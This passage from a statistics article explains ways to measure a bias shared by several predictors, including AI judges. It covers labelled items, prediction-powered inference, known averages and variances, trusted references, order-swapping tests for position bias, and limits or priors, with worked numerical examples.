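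Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and the model limits every test based on human labels. When they simulated such a bias, their test still passed fewer than 5% of the models that were noisier than the people. So the test can still compare the model's random errors with people's, but it doesn't measure how far both are from the truth.

One of their datasets, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, has correct labels from another source. The average person labels 94% of the photographs correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. People were right so often on this dataset that few of their mistakes could be widespread. On most of the other datasets, human judgment is the only standard available. That may be enough for a question of taste, such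 as which of two pictures people prefer, but on a question of fact a model could pass by repeating a common misconception.

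## Information that makes a shared bias measurable

The outputs determine every relative bias, so if we know the bias of one predictor, we can calculate all the others. One extra equation is therefore enough if it relates the outputs to the ground truth. Let f(x) be the output of a predictor whose average error is b.

| Information | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Correct values for m items | b ≈ average of f(x) − y(x) over those items |
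| The average of the truth | b = average output − average truth |
| An unbiased reference r(x) | b = average of f(x) − r(x) |
| A change that affects truth and bias differently | a second equation in the same two unknowns |
| Limits on the truth or on the bias | a range for b |

### Labelled items

If someone supplies the correct values for m items, the predictor's average error on them estimates b. The standard error of this estimate is sd/√m, where sd is the standard deviation of the predictor's errors. With an sd of 2, 16 labels give a standard error of 0.5, so a bias of 1 is two standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for detection. By chance, an estimate from 16 labels would still fall below that threshold about half the time, and detecting the bias four times out of five takes about 32 labels. Smaller biases need far more labels, with 1,600 needed to put a bias of 0.1 two standard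 errors from zero.

Measuring a bias that varies by item requires labels across the range. Suppose thermometers read ten per cent too high and also have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. With eight labels at 10 degrees and eight at 30, the standard error of the estimated percentage is five points, so the bias is just detectable. With labels at 15 and 25 degrees, the same precision takes 64 labels instead of 16. Labelling only the extremes is efficient, but it can't show whether the error grows in a straight line between them.

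The labels also have to measure the right thing. In the drone survey whose ground heights were off by 0.23 metres, Asadi had already aligned the models to satellite positions for the cameras, but this did not remove the error. Only surveyed points on the ground revealed it. The ground points could also miss errors. In one corrupted model, 8 of 169 cameras were more than five metres out of place, but the error at the ground points was the same as in other models from the same set of image matches, because the points lay in an undamaged part of the survey. The points could be marked in the photographs only to within about 6 centimetres, so they could not have revealed errors much smaller than that.

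If people label only the items on which the predictors disagree, they skip the items most likely to contain an undetected shared error. Suppose AI judges are unanimous on 90% of items and wrong on a tenth of those, and their majority verdict is wrong on half of the rest. The true error rate is 14%. Labelling only the disputed items gives an estimate of 50%, and no weighting can correct it because there are no labels for the unanimous items. Taking half the labels from each group gives 30%, which we can correct to 14% by weighting each group by its share of all items.

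### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Often the aim is to estimate the average truth, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct, when a judge has graded all the answers and people have graded only a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate it as

(average prediction on N unlabelled items) − (average of f(x) − y(x) on m labelled items).

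The second term is the estimate of b from the previous section. The result is unbiased even if the predictor is bad, as long as the labelled items are a random sample and the predictor did not learn from them. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with confidence intervals for each.

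The variance of the estimate is

(variance of the errors)/m + (variance of the predictions)/N.

Unlabelled items shrink only the second term. The first term contains the variance of the errors, not their average, so a judge that scores every answer two points too high is as useful here as an unbiased one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) proposes comparing automatic metrics by how much human labelling they save, which a constant bias does not affect.

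For yes-or-no verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a formula equivalent to an error variance of w − (p − θ)², where w is the share of verdicts that are wrong, p is the share of answers the judge approves, and θ is the share that are actually good. Suppose 60% of answers are good, and a judge approves 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The error variance is then 0.07, while labels without a judge have a variance of θ(1 − θ) = 0.24. With a very large N, each human label used with the judge therefore adds about as much precision as three and a half labels without one.

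A lenient judge can make the estimate less precise. In the earlier study of comments on faulty programs, 7.6% of the comments were invalid. If a judge approved 96% of the valid comments and 75% of the invalid ones, its errors would have a variance of 0.094, compared with 0.070 for the labels alone. Reaching the same precision would take a third more labels with this judge than without it.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by giving the predictions a weight, λ. The estimate becomes

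(average of the m labels) + λ × (average prediction on unlabelled items − average prediction on labelled items).

A weight of 0 ignores the predictor, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight depends on how closely predictions follow the truth, which the user estimates from the labels. With the best weight, the fraction of labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between prediction and truth, according to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). The lenient judge has a correlation of about 0.24, so it would save about 6% of the labels.

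*PPI++* claims confidence intervals that "always improve" on those from labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is guaranteed only as the number of labels becomes large, because the estimate of λ is noisy when labels are few. For normally distributed data and unlimited predictions, the method beats labels alone with m labels only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(m − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. With 20 labels, using the lenient judge's predictions would therefore do about as well as using the labels alone.

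Mani and colleagues also find that using the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the estimate tends to make the intervals too narrow. Splitting the labels into two halves and using each half to choose λ for the other avoids this, but raises the threshold to 0.35 for 20 labels. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports statistics based on a judge only when there are at least 15 human labels. With enough labels, its corrected tests remained reliable even when a simulated judge had several biases at once, while tests on uncorrected scores produced false positives.

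The choice of labelled items matters more than the choice of formula. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of prediction-powered inference on house prices predicted from satellite images. When the chance that a price was missing depended on the price itself, every version was biased, and so was the estimate from labels alone. Someone who knows only the prices of cheap houses can't work out how far off the predictions are for expensive ones. Song and colleagues also found that the intervals were too narrow when the predictor had been trained on the same labels, because a predictor makes smaller errors on items it was trained on.

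Newer versions relax some of these requirements. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) lets users deliberately label some kinds of items more often, as in the example of the disputed verdicts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers rankings of AI models in which earlier human answers determine which two models people compare next. For a bias that varies by item, *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) estimates the average truth for one particular kind of item rather than for all items. It relies mainly on labels for similar items, so it needs more labels in total to reach the same precision.

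### Known statistics of the truth

If we know the average true value, we can subtract it from a predictor's average output to get the predictor's bias, without any labelled items. The three thermometers on the wall all averaged 17.5 degrees. If weather records put the average for those mornings at 15.5, each thermometer reads two degrees too high. But any error in the assumed average causes an error of the same size in the estimate of b. If this year was a degree warmer than the records suggest, the true bias is only one degree.

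For yes-or-no verdicts, knowing the true average gives only the net bias, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections offset each other. The judge in an earlier example approved 62% of answers when 60% were good, a net bias of two points. Yet 14% of its verdicts were wrong, with 8% being approvals of bad answers and 6% rejections of good ones.

A known variance of the truth says nothing about a constant bias, but it can reveal a shared error that varies from item to item. If this error is unrelated to the truth and the predictors' other errors are independent, its variance is

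v = Cov(f_i, f_j) − Var(y),

where Cov is the covariance between two predictors' outputs. Suppose the true temperatures have a variance of 25 and two thermometers have a covariance of 29. Then v is 4. Like the two-cornered hat, this estimate is fragile. If we know the variance of the truth only to within 10%, v could be anything from 1.5 to 6.5.

The formula also fails if the shared error is correlated with the true value. If the true temperature has a variance of 25, two thermometers that both read ten per cent too high have a covariance of 1.21 × 25 = 30.25. The formula then gives 30.25 − 25 = 5.25, but the variance of the shared error is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25.

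Predictive models usually violate the assumption in another way. A good model that lacks some relevant information makes predictions that vary less than the truth. Suppose two models both make the best possible predictions from data that explain 80% of the truth's variance of 25. Their outputs are identical and have a variance of 20, so the formula gives v = 20 − 25 = −5. The shared error's actual variance is +5. The formula gets the sign wrong because the error is uncorrelated with the predictions, not with the truth as the formula assumes.

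Dror, Nadler and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Regression*, designed a method for such models. They assume that the mean and variance of the truth are known, and that the models' deviations from the best possible predictor are uncorrelated with one another. This allows all the models to share the error that even the best predictor makes. They use the known mean to correct each model's bias. The covariance of models i and j is then

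C_ij = G + a_i + a_j,

where G is the variance of the best predictor's output and a_i measures how model i's deviation is related to that output. With at least three models, these equations determine every a_i if we know G. But any G between zero and the variance of the truth fits the same covariances. Increasing G by q lowers each a_i by q/2 and each model's estimated mean squared error by q. The models keep their ranking, but their estimated errors can all shift together by as much as the variance of the truth.

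Dror and colleagues choose the value of G at which the solution best matches the main pattern in the covariance matrix. They justify this choice for models that are all close to the best predictor. They then combine the models, giving more weight to those that appear more accurate.

They tested the method on 18 tasks, such as predicting flight delays and the output of a power plant, with ten models for each. To two decimal places, its error was lower than that of a simple average on twelve tasks, equal on three and higher on two. On the remaining task, predicting the time people spend in extramarital affairs, the method classified the models as too weak to be worth combining. One of the largest gains was for flights from one airport, where the mean squared error was 46% of the variance of the delays, compared with 58% for the average. The method also beat the average for three of four proteins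 in a competition to predict protein concentrations in breast cancer cells.

The method was less reliable at picking the best single model. In a task that involved predicting the time needed to convert online videos, the model with the lowest estimated error had a true error of 34% of the variance, while the best model's was 10%. These tests also show little about how to obtain the mean and variance in practice. Dror and colleagues suggest using past experience, earlier observations or physical principles, but past experience and observations can be misleading if conditions change.

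### A trusted reference

A reference is another predictor that we assume is right on average, as in triple collocation. The average difference between f and the reference is then b. The reference can be imprecise, but we then need more items. If the predictor and the reference have independent scatter, with sds of 2 and 5, their differences have an sd of about 5.4. Putting a bias of 1 two standard errors from zero then takes 116 items, compared with 16 if we have the exact correct values. The extra comparisons may still be easy to make.

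The comparison can't test the assumption that the reference is unbiased. If the reference reads one degree too high, the estimate of b is one degree too low.

People often justify a reference by comparing it with other instruments. Balasubramaniam and Ruf acknowledge that the wind models used as references lack absolute calibration, but suggest that comparisons with several other sources can often determine a reference's scale reliably. Such comparisons reveal only relative scale, so if the reference and all the other sources read ten per cent too high, the reference will appear correct. A reference is more convincing if it works on a different principle from the predictors and was not calibrated using them or data they depend on.

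### Changes that affect truth and bias differently

A spirit level can reveal its own bias without a reference. Suppose it shows a slope of 3 millimetres per metre on a shelf. If the shelf has a slope of t and the level a bias of b, then

t + b = 3.

Now turn the level end for end without moving the shelf. Relative to the level, the shelf slopes the other way, but the fault in the level stays the same. If the new reading is −1, then

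−t + b = −1.

Adding the two equations gives 2b = 2, and subtracting them gives 2t = 4, so the bias is 1 and the true slope is 2. The second reading helps because turning the level around reverses the sign of t but not of b. Repeating the first reading a thousand times would only give the sum t + b more precisely.

The method finds only an error that stays the same when the slope changes sign. If the level also overstates every slope by ten per cent, the equations become 1.1t + b = 3 and −1.1t + b = −1. Adding them still gives the correct b, but subtracting them without correcting for the overstatement gives a slope of 2, when the true slope is about 1.8.

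Developers can do something similar with AI judges that compare two answers. Many judges have a *position bias*, a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first or second. Showing the judge the same pair in both orders reverses the effect of position but leaves the quality of the answers unchanged. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, express this in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the judge prefers answer A divided by the probability that it prefers B. If θ is the judge's preference for A apart from position and β is its bias towards the first answer, the log-odds are

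ℓ_AB = 2θ + 2β when A comes first

ℓ_BA = 2θ − 2β when B comes first.

Adding and subtracting gives

θ = (ℓ_AB + ℓ_BA)/4 and β = (ℓ_AB − ℓ_BA)/4.

If we tested the judge only with A first, we could add any amount to θ and subtract it from β without changing the judge's answers. Suppose we test both orders and, leaving out ties, the judge prefers A 88% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are about 2 and 0, so θ and β are both about 0.5. Without the position bias, the judge would prefer A about 73% of the time.

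A judge usually returns a single verdict rather than a probability, so Zhang and colleagues estimate β from many pairs. In a simulation with 1,000 pairs, they estimated a bias of 0 as 0.01 but a bias of 2.0 as only 1.40. The method starts from the expectation that biases and differences in quality are fairly small, and the true ones here were large, which may explain the shortfall. A method can therefore estimate β poorly even when the data provably determine it.

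They also tested three real judges on pairs of news summaries. All three were biased towards the second summary, with estimates of β of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. At −2.35, a judge choosing between two equally good summaries would pick the second about 99% of the time. Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for only one. These three biases all point the same way, so they would not cancel as Zhang and colleagues suggest opposing position biases do when a system combines several judges. If developers showed each pair in only one order, the panel would share a bias towards the second summary, and agreement between the judges would hide it.

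Swapping the order of two answers does not reveal a preference for the longer one. If A is longer than B, it is longer in both orders, so the preference adds the same amount to both equations and becomes part of θ. Zhang and colleagues suggest extending their equations to length by treating it as a feature whose effect reverses when the answers swap places, but the length advantage moves with the answer, just as quality does. Detecting this bias requires a different change, such as padding one answer without making it better or worse. The earlier tests with emojis and fake citations made this kind of change.

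Changing a judge's setting can show that its bias depends on the setting without showing which setting is correct. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested judges that saw a few example verdicts before deciding whether to accept an answer. The answers stayed the same, and only the proportion of "yes" and "no" examples changed. A surplus of "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy of the answers by 26.8 percentage points on one set of questions about videos. Since the answers had not changed, at least one setting had to be biased. But the difference gives only the bias of one setting relative to another, so the researchers needed human verdicts to show that the surplus of "yes" examples was at fault. A surplus of "no" examples left the judge close to the human consensus. The paper recommends both balancing the examples and checking the judge against people, since balance doesn't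 correct the judge's other mistakes.

Neither kind of change settles whose judgment counts as the truth. For the news summaries, Zhang and colleagues also had labels from three experts and five crowdworkers. They withheld one person's labels at a time and predicted them from the rest. Using only human labels, they predicted crowdworkers' labels correctly 68.9% of the time and experts' labels 43.7% of the time. After they added GPT-4o-mini's verdicts in both orders, accuracy fell to 42.3% for crowdworkers and rose to 65.3% for experts. Adding one judge moved the estimated truth from the crowdworkers' view to the experts'. Someone who trusts experts more may prefer the second result, but the reason for that trust comes from outside the data.

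### Limits on the truth or on the bias

Even without an exact value, we may know that the truth lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. If f(x) = y(x) + b, every output must satisfy

f(x) − U ≤ b ≤ f(x) − L.

Relative humidity normally lies between 0 and 100%. If sensors with negligible scatter give readings from 30% to 104%, their shared bias is between 4 and 30 points, because the highest reading is 4 points above the upper limit and the lowest is 30 points above the lower one. More items can narrow this range of possible biases only if their true values are close to a limit. A reading in thick fog, when the humidity must be nearly 100%, is almost as good as a labelled item. With noisy sensors, the range is wider because scatter can also push a reading past the limit.

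Limits on probabilities work in a similar way. Suppose raters must choose between two answers and pick at random when they consider them equally good. If they choose A 70% of the time, real ties could make up anything from 0 to 60% of the comparisons. At 60%, A would be better in the remaining 40% and win half the ties, for a total of 70%, and B would never be better. Collecting more forced choices can't narrow this range. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by letting raters answer "tie".

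A *prior* is a probability distribution that describes what we believe about a quantity before seeing the data. Suppose our prior for the thermometers' shared bias has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 degree. Weather records suggest an average temperature of 15.5 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2. The thermometers average 17.5 degrees, which is two degrees higher. If both priors are normal distributions, we should attribute 1²/(1² + 2²), or one fifth, of this gap to the bias. The estimated bias is then 0.4 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The readings have hardly reduced the uncertainty, and more readings would not reduce it to zero, because they measure only the sum of the average true temperature and the bias.

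A prior can still give a more realistic margin of error. In the earlier study of Senate polls, the average of seven polls had a standard error of about 1.1 points from scatter alone, or a 95% margin of about 2 points. The shared bias averaged 2.1 points in absolute value. If it follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation is about 2.6 points, and including it raises the margin to about 5.6 points. The wider margin doesn't show pollsters which way to correct their estimates. It also depends on future biases being about as large as past ones, an assumption that was badly wrong for inflation forecasts after 2020.

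### More data without outside information

Adding more items does not help measure a constant shared bias unless something is known about their true values. If 16 labels give an estimate of the bias b with a standard error of 0.5, a million extra predictions on unlabeled items leave it at 0.5.

Adding predictors with the same bias doesn't reveal it either, but it can make an estimate of the bias from existing labels more precise. Suppose four predictors share a bias, and each also has errors with a variance of 4. If those errors are independent, averaging the predictors before comparing them with the 16 labels halves the standard error of the estimated bias, from 0.5 to 0.25. If half the variance comes from an error they share on each item, the standard error falls only to 0.40, and adding more such predictors can't bring it below 0.35.

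Combining the outputs in a more sophisticated way does not remove b either. A neural network that combines the predictors can learn to subtract b only if its training data includes correct values (labels).
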